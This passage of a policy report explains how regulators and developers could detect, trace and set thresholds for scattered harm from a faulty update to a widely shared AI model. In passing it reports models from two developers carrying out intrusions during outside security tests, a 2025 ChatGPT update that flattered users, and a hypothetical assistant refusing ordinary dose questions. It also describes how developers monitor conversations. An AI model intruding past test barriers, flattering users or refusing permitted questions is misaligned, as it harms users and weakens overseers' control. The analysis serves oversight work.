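The framework can also miss a faulty update altogether, so it is better suited to annual reviews than to raising alarms. It compares whole periods and cannot detect a rise that reverses within one. A fault that lasted six days would add about 18,000 harms to a normal yearly total of 365,000, an increase of just under 5%, which counts as flat. If use holds steady, the update would be Escalating on the simple grid, but in the version that allows for uncertainty, any flat trend makes the result Unclassifiable. A fourfold rise in harm would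 then get no useful label, even with precise data showing that use had not changed.

### Reports from the people affected

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, by Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), uses individual reports to find groups of people whom a system harms unusually often. Its test compares a group's share of reports with its share of users, so it requires the number of users in each group but not the number harmed. If men under 30 are 10% of users but send 30% of the reports, they are overrepresented by a factor of 3.

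A group may also report more readily than others, so the paper gives a way to allow for it. Let β be the factor by which a group is overrepresented, and let *c* be the most by which its reports per actual harm could exceed the average. Then

Group's risk relative to the average ≥ β / c

If a group is overrepresented in the reports by a factor of 1.75 and reports at most 25% more readily than average, its true risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The analyst has to assume the 25% limit because they cannot estimate it from the reports alone.

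Dai and colleagues ran the test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The test rechecks each group after every report and divides the permitted error among all 29 groups, so that the repeated checks don't produce extra false alarms. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the size of the excess it was set to detect. The earliest alarm would have come on February 22, 2021. But the analysts already knew which side effect to look for, and in practice somebody has to suspect it first.

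Detection was harder with mortgages, for which the team took real data on 183,000 refused applicants and simulated who would complain. Most versions of the method found groups in which lenders had refused financially healthy applicants unusually often. But when applicants in poor financial health complained most, one version flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 5% above normal. In all 100 trials under the most demanding setting, another version flagged no one within 40,000 reports.

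This method detects uneven harm rather than a rise over time. If the faulty update affects everyone who uses the shared model equally, no age group or sex will be overrepresented in the reports. An analyst could instead treat the users of each AI model as a group. Suppose again that ten models of equal size each cause 1,000 harms a day until one of them receives the faulty update. That model's share of reports would rise from 10% to 31%, while its share of use stayed at 10%. The comparison works only if each report identifies the model behind the product, which most complaints cannot do.

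*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems in which members of the public report bad experiences with a particular AI system and an administrator looks for patterns across the reports. The researchers knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a large complaint database, but it passes each complaint to the company concerned and focuses on resolving it. Academic researchers have found troubling patterns in the same data, so someone assigned to look for them could find them too.

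Social media partly fills the gap. In April 2025, users' posts alerted OpenAI to an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse dangerous ideas, and the company withdrew it within about a week. Dai and colleagues note that this fault spread because it was easy to show and often funny. A $300 fee or a missed appointment is neither easy to show nor funny, so it is less likely to spread. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about therapy and personal attachment on a Reddit forum began increasing faster on May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Public posts can date a change quite precisely, but they cannot show how many people it affected.

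### Checking a sample instead of waiting for complaints

An organization can also look for errors itself. *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare* (Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker, 2026) proposes a measure for clinical AI called P(harm). It is the estimated probability that a patient encounter involving AI has, in the judgment of independent reviewers, a bad outcome of at least a chosen severity within a chosen time. Each estimate applies to one declared task and one model version, and it adjusts for how ill the patients were.

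The proposal lists five ways in which small clinical harms might accumulate. The paper calls one of them, correlated failure of a supplier or foundation model across several hospitals, less mature than the rest. A hospital cannot use P(harm) to show that the AI caused bad outcomes unless it has a valid comparison, such as similar patients treated without the AI. The paper is a perspective article, its evidence is early and mixed, and both authors disclose links to companies in the field.

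Reviewing a sample of a shared model's outputs is useful because the result doesn't depend on who complains. Suppose each of the 500 organizations in the example checked 20 randomly chosen outputs a day. Together they would check 10,000 and expect to find 0.5 harms a day before the update and 2 after it. A CUSUM with the same limit of 6.9 would detect the rise in about five days. One organization checking only its own 20 outputs a day would need more than seven years.

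The reviewers would have to be extremely accurate because the errors are so rare. If they wrongly marked one output in 1,000 as harmful, they would add ten false findings a day, and a rise in real errors from 0.5 to 2 a day would only raise the total from 10.5 to 12. Detection would then take about 67 days, roughly as long as it takes one organization using complaints alone. The severity threshold also matters, because a hospital that counts only serious outcomes in its P(harm) would leave out minor harms.

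### Publicity, delay and missing baselines

Under-reporting distorts a trend less than a total. If people always report 2% of harms, a fourfold rise in harms produces a fourfold rise in reports, so an analyst can measure the rise without knowing the reporting rate. Low reporting slows detection because it leaves fewer reports to count, but it doesn't make harms appear to rise. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite estimates that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of even serious drug reactions, and drug regulators still learn a good deal from the rest.

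Complaint counts are harder to interpret when the share of harms that people report changes, as it does after a news story. Brownstein and colleagues checked for a similar problem by comparing heart attack admissions with admissions for appendicitis, pneumonia and influenza, and aneurysms of the abdominal aorta. The other admissions had not followed the same pattern, so the two hospitals hadn't just become busier. A bank could compare complaints about its assistant with complaints about lost cards. If both rise, the cause is probably not the AI. A news story about AI errors would raise only complaints about the assistant, so the analyst could also check when the reported harms happened. A jump in complaints about errors from before the update would suggest that publicity had increased reporting.

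A real rise in harm attracts reporters, so an analyst who corrects for media attention by discounting every increase in incident reports that coincides with news coverage may miss it.

Late reports also delay the alarm. In the self-driving study, an average of 170 days passed between an incident and its report. Even a short reporting delay slows a test that would otherwise take a day. If customers in the example discovered wrong fees only on monthly statements, sent out evenly over 30 days, the additional reports would build up gradually, and the pooled test would raise the alarm on about the twelfth day. If a regulator collected only monthly totals, as the previous section suggested it might, the alarm could come up to a month after the update.

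Analysts can often reconstruct usage figures, but not always in time. Developers and deployers know how many outputs their systems produce but rarely publish the number, and proxies such as website traffic or user surveys may be off by far more than 10%. An error that large is tolerable when harm quadruples, but it makes the result useless for detecting a 10% rise.

A baseline drawn from recent weeks can rise along with the harms. Suppose an office compares each week with the average of the previous 13 weeks. Harms that grow by 1% a week will always be only about 7% above that average, even though they double in about 70 weeks. If a sudden fault raises the rate of harm, the baseline will consist entirely of bad weeks after 13 weeks, and the higher rate will look normal. A second, fixed baseline from an earlier period avoids this, but products and their users change, so a comparison with three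 years ago becomes hard to interpret.

Many organizations have no baseline from before they used AI. Boston's hospitals had two years of heart-attack records from before the new painkillers because they were already coding diagnoses. Few banks or schools will have counted the wrong fees or rejected forms their staff produced before they bought an assistant, and those that did may have defined an error differently. It is still possible to detect a faulty update by comparing harms after it with those in the weeks before, but without an older baseline no one can say whether the ordinary 1,000 harms a day are more or fewer than people would have caused.

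## Tracing scattered failures to one model

An alarm shows when harm rose and by how much, but not what caused it. In the invented example, the faulty update raises reports from 20 a day to 80, but a new version of a payment program that many of the 500 organizations share could do the same. An investigator has to find something that the failing cases share and the others lack, and then check whether it caused the failures.

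The people closest to a failure seldom have the facts needed to trace it to a model. A bank's customers usually cannot know which model its assistant uses. The bank knows which developer it pays, but if it always uses the newest version, it may have no record of which version was running on a given day. Many deployers publish neither the developer nor the version.

The EU's grouping rules require only that failures have the "same apparent root cause". That is enough to open an inquiry, but an official will need stronger evidence to order a developer to withdraw a model version.

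### Horizon: one fault, hundreds of local explanations

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, liable for it. Over about 15 years, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offenses in cases that relied on Horizon data.

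In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. One fault in 2010 affected about 60 of more than 11,000 branches, so a subpostmaster who asked the neighboring branches would probably have found no one with the same problem. Several subpostmasters remembered the helpline telling them that nobody else had reported it. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but the Post Office at first resisted disclosing it in court.

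Each shortfall had a plausible local explanation, and an investigation of one branch could not disprove it because the evidence came from the system that might be at fault. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and subpostmasters had little access to such evidence. Some shortfalls may well have been real, so investigators would still have had to examine individual branches after they knew about the bugs.

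Staff who handle errors from a shared model could easily repeat this mistake. A manager who finds a wrongly rejected benefit claim may blame the caseworker who approved the assistant's draft. If managers at 100 agencies do the same, they will record 100 cases of carelessness and miss the faulty update that caused the errors.

### PulseNet: a fingerprint that links distant cases

Food poisoning raises a similar problem, because a contaminated product may make only one or two people ill in each state. In 1996, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up PulseNet, a network of public health laboratories. When a patient's sample contains a bacterium such as *Salmonella*, a laboratory determines the bacterium's genetic fingerprint, now by sequencing its whole genome, and adds it to a shared database. Bacteria from one source are closely related, so nearly identical fingerprints from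 distant patients suggest that they ate the same food.

In November 2008, PulseNet staff noticed 13 *Salmonella* samples from 12 states with the same unusual fingerprint. The fingerprint could not show which food was responsible, so investigators asked patients what they had eaten, compared their answers with those of healthy people, and tested suspect foods. The evidence led to one peanut company whose ingredients were in thousands of products made by other firms. By the following spring, health officials had confirmed more than 700 illnesses in 46 states.

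Like the peanut ingredient, a shared model reaches the public inside products that carry other companies' names. But a wrong fee has no genome that investigators can use to trace it, and the text "your fee is $300" doesn't show which model produced it. The nearest equivalent is a record of the model and version, made when the model gives the answer. Without that record, investigators have to work backward from less direct evidence.

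### What reporting forms record about the model

Incident reports are an obvious place for this information. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the framework of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Seven of the framework's 29 criteria are mandatory. The name and version of the system or product are optional, as is the date the incident first occurred.

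The European Union has two forms for reporting serious AI incidents. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as credit-scoring software, would use the European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). The Commission says in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) that it seeks alignment with the OECD framework. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate template, published on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, lists its contents.

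Outside government, editors at the AI Incident Database fill in separate fields for the developer, the deployer and the systems involved. Sidhu and colleagues have drafted their own template.

| Form | Model and version | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Perset and colleagues, OECD | Optional name and version of the "system(s)/product(s)" | Mandatory choice, such as direct cause or contributing factor |
| European Commission, high-risk systems | System name, "Model" and software version | Likely cause, then root cause in the final report |
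| act legal, general-purpose models | The model involved | Chain of events, then a root cause analysis |
| AI Incident Database | Product or model, if known | How AI was implicated, in a short description |
| Sidhu and colleagues, proposal | Mandatory model name and version | Suspected factors, with "unknown" as an option |

The "Model" field in the draft form for high-risk systems probably refers to a product model, because it sits beside boxes for catalogue, serial and batch numbers. The form has no separate field for an underlying general-purpose model or its supplier. A company whose credit-scoring product runs on the shared model could fill in every box truthfully without naming that model. The developer's report would name the model but might not list the affected products. An official who had both reports might find no common identifier to match them.

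Making the model's name a mandatory field would help with reports from companies, but most members of the public would have to guess. The draft by Sidhu and colleagues lets reporters mark dates and numbers of victims as unknown, but not the model's name. The AI Incident Database has an entry, *Unknown generative AI tools*, for cases where nobody has identified the system, which at least avoids recording a guess.

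Guesses could mislead an analyst who looks only at totals. Suppose ten models each receive 20 reports a day until the faulty update raises one model's count to 80. Half the people who report identify their model correctly, and the other half name the best-known model, which is working normally. Reports naming the best-known model rise from 110 a day to 140, while those naming the faulty one rise from 10 to 40. The best-known model still has the larger total, but reports naming the faulty one have quadrupled. The analyst should compare each model's count with its own earlier counts.

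### What database editors say about missing causes

People who run incident databases doubt that better reporting forms would be enough. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some facts, including whether the AI caused the harm, may be impossible to establish even if reporting is compulsory. Developers and deployers know more than outsiders, but their logs may be incomplete, and customers may have altered the system by supplying their own data.

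Reports of repeated failures often lack the technical details that would distinguish one crash or false answer from the next. The database's editors proposed cataloging "incident variants", which share the causes and systems of a known incident and produce similar harms. But an editor must already know the cause to apply this label. And because variants must produce similar harms, a wrong bank fee and a rejected school form would not count as variants of the same incident, even if one update caused both.

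Paeth and colleagues say that when a harm is spread over thousands of people, its effect may be unobservable in any individual case. The AI Incident Database includes such incidents, although they are perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare. One of the classification systems it hosts labels each suspected cause as "known" or "potential", so that editors can upgrade or downgrade it later. An investigator tracing a faulty update could use the same labels.

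Marko Grobelnik, who co-chairs the OECD's expert group on AI incidents, said at a summit in New Delhi that in current monitoring "we don't have any notion of causality" (Business Standard, 2026).

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, find that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from incidents. Their study of nine safety-critical industries suggests that companies might withhold this information partly because it could be used to hold them responsible. Few reporting systems both hold companies responsible and get the candid reports an industry needs to learn. A deployer may gladly name the model if that shifts the blame to the developer, who has less to gain from naming the version.

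### Records of which products use which model

If someone keeps a list of the products that use a model, an investigator doesn't have to ask complainants about the model, because a complaint about a particular bank's assistant would be enough to identify it. The developer's billing records contain much of this list. The rest is in deployers' purchasing files, especially when they buy through a cloud company or software vendor whose customers the developer doesn't know.

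Wei and Heim describe how aviation combines such partial sources. One study estimated that US authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the database's entries and added details to another 7% that other people had reported. For AI, a deployer's complaint file and a developer's usage log could complement each other in the same way if both contained the time of the answer and an account number.

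The list can be wrong about a particular answer. Some products send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or switch to a second supplier during an outage. A bank listed under one developer may therefore have been using another developer's model when it gave the wrong fee.

A popular model will turn up in many failures that it did not cause. Suppose it runs inside 40% of all products. If three products fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three use it is 0.4³, or about 1 in 16. For ten products, the chance is about 1 in 9,500. Three failures on the same popular model are therefore weak evidence of a common cause, but ten are enough to justify an investigation. The cause could still be another supplier that the ten products share.

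### Matching the start of the failures to a release

If harms began on the day of an update, the update is a likely cause. The developer knows when it released each update, and each deployer knows when it switched. The dates of the harms are less reliable. Editors of the AI Incident Database use the date of the event if they can find it. Otherwise, they may use the date of a legal filing or a first report or, as a last resort, the publication date. For European reports, Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission has not defined the end date, which could mean when the system was repaired or when the harm ended.

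When deployers switch to a faulty version on different days, the effect is harder to see in the total number of reports but easier to link to the switch. Suppose ten of the 500 organizations switch each day for 50 days. Total reports then rise by about one a day, from 20 a day to 80, which could look like gradual growth in use. But the analyst can count each organization's reports by the number of days before or after its own switch. Together, the organizations have about 600 reports in the 30 days before switching and about 2,400 in the 30 days after. A news story or a change in the law would be unlikely to cause increases that match each organization's switch date.

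A match with a single date is much weaker evidence, because developers make many changes. If a developer alters the model, its standing instructions or a filter on one day in five, chosen at random, then about half of all dates will fall on the day of a change or within two days after one. An investigator who searches the release log will therefore often find a change that fits, even if that change didn't cause the failures. The search can also miss the real cause if the developer doesn't log changes to filters as releases.

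Some harms have no clear starting date. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It remains unclear exactly when the faulty components entered the decision process.

### Rerunning the failed inputs

The most direct check is to give the same inputs to the suspected version and the previous one. If the new version gave customers the wrong fees and the old version answers the same questions correctly, the update is probably the cause. The deployer has the customers' questions and the developer has the old version, so neither can run the full test alone.

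Rerunning a question requires more than its text, because the answer may also have depended on the deployer's instructions, the documents the assistant retrieved and the model's settings. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organizations log inputs, outputs, version identifiers and configuration, and keep a time-stamped record of updates, fine-tuning and changes to safety filters. They also recommend logs that show any tampering. The OECD framework has an optional field for the steps needed to reproduce an incident.

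An investigator who runs failed questions on the old version and compares the results with the new version's original failures can make a harmless update look faulty. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a question that produced an error once may produce a correct answer the next time. Suppose 200 questions failed on the new version, and each has a 30% chance of failing again on either version. The old version will fail on about 60 of them. That looks like a 70% improvement, but the new version would also fail on only about 60 if rerun. The investigator should therefore rerun the questions on both versions and compare those results.

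Testing only questions that the new version got wrong also biases the comparison toward the old one. Two equally accurate versions may have different weak spots, so the old version would do well on the new one's failures without being more accurate overall. A fairer test uses randomly chosen questions, though it has to be large. In the example, the old version would make about 5 harmful errors on 100,000 random questions, and the new one about 20. A simple program could check answers about bank fees against the published price list, but expert reviewers would have to read the medical advice.

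Nobody can rerun a failure if the developer has deleted the old version of the model or the deployer has deleted the conversations. According to act legal, developers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must keep incident documentation for at least five years. That helps only if somebody recorded the relevant inputs before anyone suspected an incident.

### Comparing users of other models

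Epidemiologists asked healthy people what they had eaten because peanut butter on a patient's list means little if everyone eats it. Investigators of AI failures can likewise compare organizations that use the suspected model with similar organizations that use another. If complaints rise equally in both groups, the update is probably not the cause.

The calculation subtracts one group's change from the other's. Before the update, the example has 1 report per million outputs, and afterward it has 4. Suppose that banks using other models also started at 1 and rose to 1.2 when new rules on fees took effect. The rules presumably explain a rise of 0.2 in both groups, which leaves 2.8 for the update:

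Rise due to the update = (4 − 1) − (1.2 − 1) = 2.8

Usually nobody has all the data needed to trace scattered failures to one model. Each developer knows how much its own model is used, and a banking supervisor can collect complaints about several models from banks but not from schools. A central office would need both the usage figures and the complaint figures.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the update. That may be false if one model's customers are mostly large banks and the other's are small clinics. The comparison model may also have the same fault, because it inherited it or was trained similarly, in which case the subtraction removes part of the harm the investigator is trying to measure.

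### Rollback as a test

Restoring the previous version of the model can stop the harms and also tests whether the update caused them. The case against the update is strong if harms fall back to the baseline after the developer restores the old version and return after it releases the same update again. But releasing the update again to confirm the cause would harm people, so an investigator will rarely have the second result.

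The developer can get a clearer result by rolling back a random half of the organizations first. In the example, the 250 that return to the old version would send about 10 reports the next day, and the other 250 would send about 40. If the rollback had no effect, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 80,000 days. However, the other half would spend one more day on the faulty version, which would cause about 1,500 extra harms and cost about $450,000. Rolling everyone back at once avoids this, but then the developer can only compare the results with the days before, when other things may also have been different.

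The result of a rollback can be misleading. Complaints about earlier errors will keep arriving afterward, so an investigator should sort reports by the date of the error. Some deployers may have rewritten their instructions to suit the new version, and the old version may perform badly with them. If the fault is in a safety filter that serves both versions, restoring the old model won't fix it, and the developer may wrongly conclude that its update was harmless.

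A successful rollback does not show which part of the update was defective. An emergency office can act without knowing this, because restoring the old version stops the harm whatever the defect was. The engineers still need to find the defect, or they may put it into the next release.

### When the shared cause is not the model

Organizations that share a model may also share something else that is the real cause of their failures. This could happen even to developers. In 2026, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had carried out intrusions during tests run with an outside firm. Both companies had used Irregular, which specializes in testing the security of AI systems.

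A database that sorted incidents by model or developer would separate these two, even though the same firm ran both tests. An investigator who grouped them by tester would want to know whether both tests had the same weakness in the barriers between the test environment and outside systems. Having a tester in common does not prove that the firm's setup was to blame. The two models may have behaved alike because their developers trained them in similar ways, and a firm that tests for many developers will appear in many incidents, much as a popular model does.

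The methods above can separate these explanations if the companies cooperate. Investigators could run the same models in another firm's environment, and run other developers' models in Irregular's. The setup would be the most likely cause if any capable model intruded but only in Irregular's environment, and the models would be if those two intruded wherever they ran. Both could also contribute, since a weak barrier may do no harm until a model is capable enough to get through it. Each developer can test its own model, but Irregular would have to supply details of its environment, and the developers might not want to share details of their own systems with a competitor.

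An incident report should therefore have fields for more than the model. The draft by Sidhu and colleagues lets a reporter fill in the systems section once for each system that may have contributed, and includes a field for interactions with non-AI systems. Fields for the tester, the hosting company and the firm that installed the product would also be useful.

### What developers can see across many conversations

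A developer has an advantage over everyone else in this search because its records cover many deployers and show which model version produced each answer. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring. Automatic filters check inputs and outputs immediately, slower programs examine flagged conversations, and other programs periodically review logs for failures the filters missed. But in one study of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

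In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described hierarchical summarization, a method for finding harm that is visible only across many conversations. An AI model summarizes each interaction, then summarizes the summaries, so that a human reviewer can see what an account is doing overall and go back to the originals if something looks wrong. Anthropic developed the method to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer. For example, thousands of requests to click on advertisements may reveal a click farm, a business that sells fake clicks, even though each request looks harmless on its own. The company later described using the same approach to find automated influence operations.

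This method groups minor events, but Anthropic designed it mainly to catch customers who misuse the model. A faulty update instead spreads harmful answers thinly across customers. Each of the 500 organizations gets about eight a day among 40,000 answers, and a summary of one bank's daily activity would almost certainly leave them out. The developer could group all 4,000 errors by summarizing each model version instead of each account, but they would still be only 1 in 5,000 of the conversations.

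Even a careful reader of the conversations might miss a wrong fee, because it looks like a right one to anyone without the bank's price list. Summaries work better for faults visible in the text, such as a pharmacy assistant starting to refuse ordinary questions about doses. If the summarizing model is from the same family as the model it monitors, it may also miss the error.

Anthropic's later work has looked for subtler effects. Gomez and colleagues cite its 2026 analysis, in which it searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs of "disempowerment potential", meaning roughly that a conversation could weaken a person's judgment or control. Severe cases occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions, but they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause of the rise is hard to identify because Anthropic released new models in that time, and the people who used Claude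 and their reasons for using it may also have changed. Comparing model versions on the same kinds of conversation would help separate these explanations.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat such an analysis, because the conversations belong to the developer or its customers and often contain private information. Removing names only partly protects privacy, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from anonymized data. A regulator may not need the conversations to trace a faulty update. The developer could supply daily counts of outputs for each version and deployer, and a log of every change to the model and its filters, and the regulator could match these with complaints.

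The EU's template for general-purpose models helps a little with this. As act legal describes it, a developer must report any pattern from its monitoring that it can reasonably connect to a serious incident, including aggregate data on near misses. It may also report similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest. But the duty begins with a serious incident, and a developer that sees only a slight increase in wrong answers may never have one to report.

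## Setting a threshold for accumulated harm

After grouping the incidents and tracing them to the faulty update, an official still has to decide whether the total harm is large enough to act on. A cumulative threshold is an activation threshold applied to the total harm from a group of incidents over a period. Whoever writes one has to decide what to add up, over how long, and whether to subtract the baseline. They also have to decide whether the threshold applies to the level of harm or its rate of growth, and whether harm in five sectors counts for more than the same amount in one.

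In the invented example, 4,000 harms occur each day after the faulty update, 3,000 more than the baseline. The excess harms cost $900,000 a day. These costs total $27 million after 30 days and would take about 1,111 days to reach $1 billion. The table applies seven invented thresholds to this fault, and its last column shows when ordinary errors alone would have reached each one.

| Threshold | With the faulty update | Without it |
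|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people harmed since the count began | Day 25 | Day 100 |
| 100,000 people harmed above the baseline | Day 34 | Never |
| $10 million in any 30 days | Day 2 | Never |
| $50 million above the baseline in any 30 days | Never | Never |
| $50 million above the baseline in any 90 days | Day 56 | Never |
| $1 billion above the baseline, no time limit | Day 1,112 | Never |
| Twice the normal harm rate for seven days running | Day 7 | Never |

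Depending on the row, this is a crisis within two days, a crisis after three years, or no crisis at all.

### Total or excess, and over what window

Counting harm only within a time window keeps the total from growing until it passes any limit, but the limit can still be too close to the normal total. Ordinary errors cost $9 million in 30 days, so if people used the products about 11% more, the model would pass the $10 million limit even if nothing was wrong with it. Counting only the harm above the baseline avoids this, but only if a baseline is available.

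A window that is too short, as under the European rules, misses slow faults. The update adds at most $27 million in 30 days, so it cannot reach $50 million in that window. A longer window catches slower faults, but officials may have to wait most of a year for the total to reach the limit. A plan can use two windows. With limits of $10 million in 30 days and $50 million in a year, both measured above the baseline, the faulty update would cross the first on day 12. A smaller fault causing 500 extra harms a day would never cross the first limit, but it would cross the second on day 334.

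### What to add up

Counting people and adding up money can lead to different decisions even when every harm costs the same. The example assumes that each harm falls on a different person. Suppose instead that the same 90,000 extra customers pay the wrong fee every month. The number of people harmed above the baseline stays at 90,000 and never reaches 100,000, while the excess cost grows by $27 million a month. A plan that counts only people would treat a fault that lasts a year the same as one that lasts a month.

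Measuring harm in money has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out harms that have no price. Officials can try to include those by weighting each kind of harm and adding up the weighted cases. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 extra errors each day delay somebody's medical treatment and the rest are wrong fees of $300. If a wrong fee counts as one point and a delayed treatment as ten, the update adds 3,270 points a day and reaches 100,000 points on day 31. If a delayed treatment counts as a hundred, the update adds 5,970 points a day and reaches 100,000 on day 17. The choice of weight moves the date by two weeks, and it is a value judgment that an analyst cannot derive from the data.

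Officials also have to decide whether the limit applies to reported or estimated harms. Only 80 of the 4,000 daily harms in the example produce a report, so a limit of 100,000 reported victims would take 1,250 days to reach. Officials can estimate total harms from the reports, but the estimate depends on the reporting rate they assume. It passes 100,000 on day 13 if they assume 1%, day 25 if they assume 2%, and day 50 if they assume 4%. A plan needs to set that rate, or at least the method for choosing it, before anyone has a stake in the result.

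### Level, growth and spread

A threshold can also apply to how fast harm is growing. This catches a fault like the update early, because weekly harms jump from 7,000 to 28,000. But in the second week harms are again 28,000, so growth is zero even though harm continues at four times its old rate. Growth can also exaggerate small changes, since going from three errors a week to six is a doubling but hardly matters. Growth therefore works better as a reason to investigate than as the condition for keeping a response in force.

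It is harder to decide how the threshold should treat harm spread across sectors. Each of the five sectors in the example has an excess of $180,000 a day, or $5.4 million in 30 days. If the $10 million limit applies to each sector separately, none of them ever reaches it, although together they reach it on day 12. Some plans might combine the sectors and also lower the limit when several are affected, say from $10 million to $5 million for three or more. The example would then qualify on day 6.

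A $300 loss is no worse for the customer when a parent elsewhere has also lost $300. The argument for counting spread is that no single regulator can deal with a fault in five sectors, so coordination is justified at a lower total. It would probably be a mistake to use spread for more than that, because a popular model is always in use in many sectors and almost any fault in it would then qualify for the lower threshold.

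### Damage per resident

US disaster officials use the closest thing to a numerical threshold for declaring an emergency. When a storm or flood costs more than a state can manage, the governor can ask the president to declare a major disaster, which releases federal money. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) advises the president on the request. The eCFR's *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration* lists FEMA's criteria, starting with the estimated cost of public assistance, which pays for work such as clearing debris and repairing roads. FEMA divides that cost by the state's population and compares the result with a dollar figure called an indicator.

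The regulation sets the indicator at $1 per resident, and FEMA raises it each year with consumer prices. It was $1.11 in fiscal year 2004, according to FEMA's *Per Capita Impact Indicator and Project Thresholds*, and has been $2.01 since October 1, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math*. In Montana, which has 1,084,255 people, damage had to reach about $2.05 million at the 2025 figure of $1.89, according to Montana DES's *FY 2025 FEMA Cost Thresholds*. At $2.01, it must reach about $2.18 million. The separate minimum of $1 million per disaster affects none of the 50 states at the new figure, because all of them have more than about 498,000 people.

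Wrong bank fees would not count as public assistance, but the design can still be tried on the example. If the users live throughout the United States, which has about 330 million people, the excess costs 0.27 cents per resident per day and takes about two years to reach $2.01 per resident. Dividing by population makes sense for judging whether a state can afford its own repairs, but it is a very poor choice for harm spread thinly over many people.

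FEMA partly corrects for this by also looking at counties and tribal areas, where damage can reach tens or hundreds of dollars per person even when the statewide figure is low. For a shared model, the equivalent would be a group of users. If the benefits agencies in the example serve 2 million claimants, the same $180,000 a day in harm, divided among only those claimants, is 9 cents each and reaches $2.01 each in about 22 days.

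The regulation also has a rule for accumulation. FEMA looks at a state's disasters over the previous 12 months (24 for aid to individuals), including those that only the governor declared, and at how much of its own money the state has spent. Unlike the European grouping rules, this one does not require a common cause. A flood and a wildfire both count because both draw on the same budget. But the rule mostly counts disasters that have already been declared. Events too small to declare would count only through the money the state had spent on them.

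According to the Alabama Emergency Management Agency's *Disaster Declaration Criteria*, FEMA does not rely on an arithmetical formula alone, and the president makes the final decision. A governor can use the indicator to judge roughly when a request is worth making.

FEMA has a second indicator, about 94 times as high as the first. FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) sets it at $189 per resident for disasters declared in 2026. Above that amount, FEMA can recommend raising the federal share of eligible costs from 75% to as much as 90%. An AI plan could also use two thresholds, a low one that requires companies to share records and a high one that lets officials order a rollback.

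### Forecast accidents across a fleet

Aviation regulators have a problem much like that of a shared model. Many airlines fly the same type of aircraft, so a design defect endangers passengers on all of them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses large passenger aircraft with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which adds up the danger across the whole fleet, whoever owns the planes, and projects it forward. In simplified form,

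Expected fatal accidents = aircraft × flying hours left per aircraft × failures per hour × chance that a failure causes a fatal accident

The analysts also estimate the risk to a person on a single flight and the harm expected while airlines wait for a repair.

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down, killing all 189 people on board. An FAA analysis soon afterward forecast about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the design. The analysts assumed that about 99 flight crews in 100 would handle the malfunction. The FAA had already ordered airlines to remind pilots of an existing procedure, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. A House committee released the forecast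 that December.

The method had revealed the danger before the second crash. From a single accident, it forecast fifteen crashes, an appalling number for a modern airliner. But those crashes were spread over decades, in a fleet that would grow to several thousand planes, so the share expected in the next few months looked small. The forecast also depended on a guess that 1 crew in 100 would fail. If 1 in 10 had failed, the same calculation would have given about 150 crashes.

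A forecast for the faulty update uses outputs in place of flying hours. The update raises the rate of harmful errors by 15 in 100,000, and people receive 20 million outputs a day. If nobody acts for a year, it will cause about 1.1 million extra harms and cost $328.5 million. An official with a limit of $300 million a year could act on this forecast as soon as an analyst had confirmed the new rate, perhaps within a week, rather than waiting until day 334 for actual losses to reach the limit.

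Forecasts also let officials compare remedies. Restoring the old version within two days would allow 6,000 extra harms, at a cost of $1.8 million. Waiting 60 days for a corrected version would allow 180,000, at a cost of $54 million. The developer might still prefer to wait if the new version brings other benefits, but it would have to justify the additional 174,000 harms.

A plan would need to measure individual risk as well as the total, as the FAA does. A small model at one hospital might give 100 answers a day, of which 1 in 50 causes harm. That is only two harms a day, far too few to reach any national threshold, yet each answer is 100 times as risky as one from the faulty shared model. That hospital's patients need a limit on the rate of harm rather than on the cumulative total.

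### One rating for two retailers

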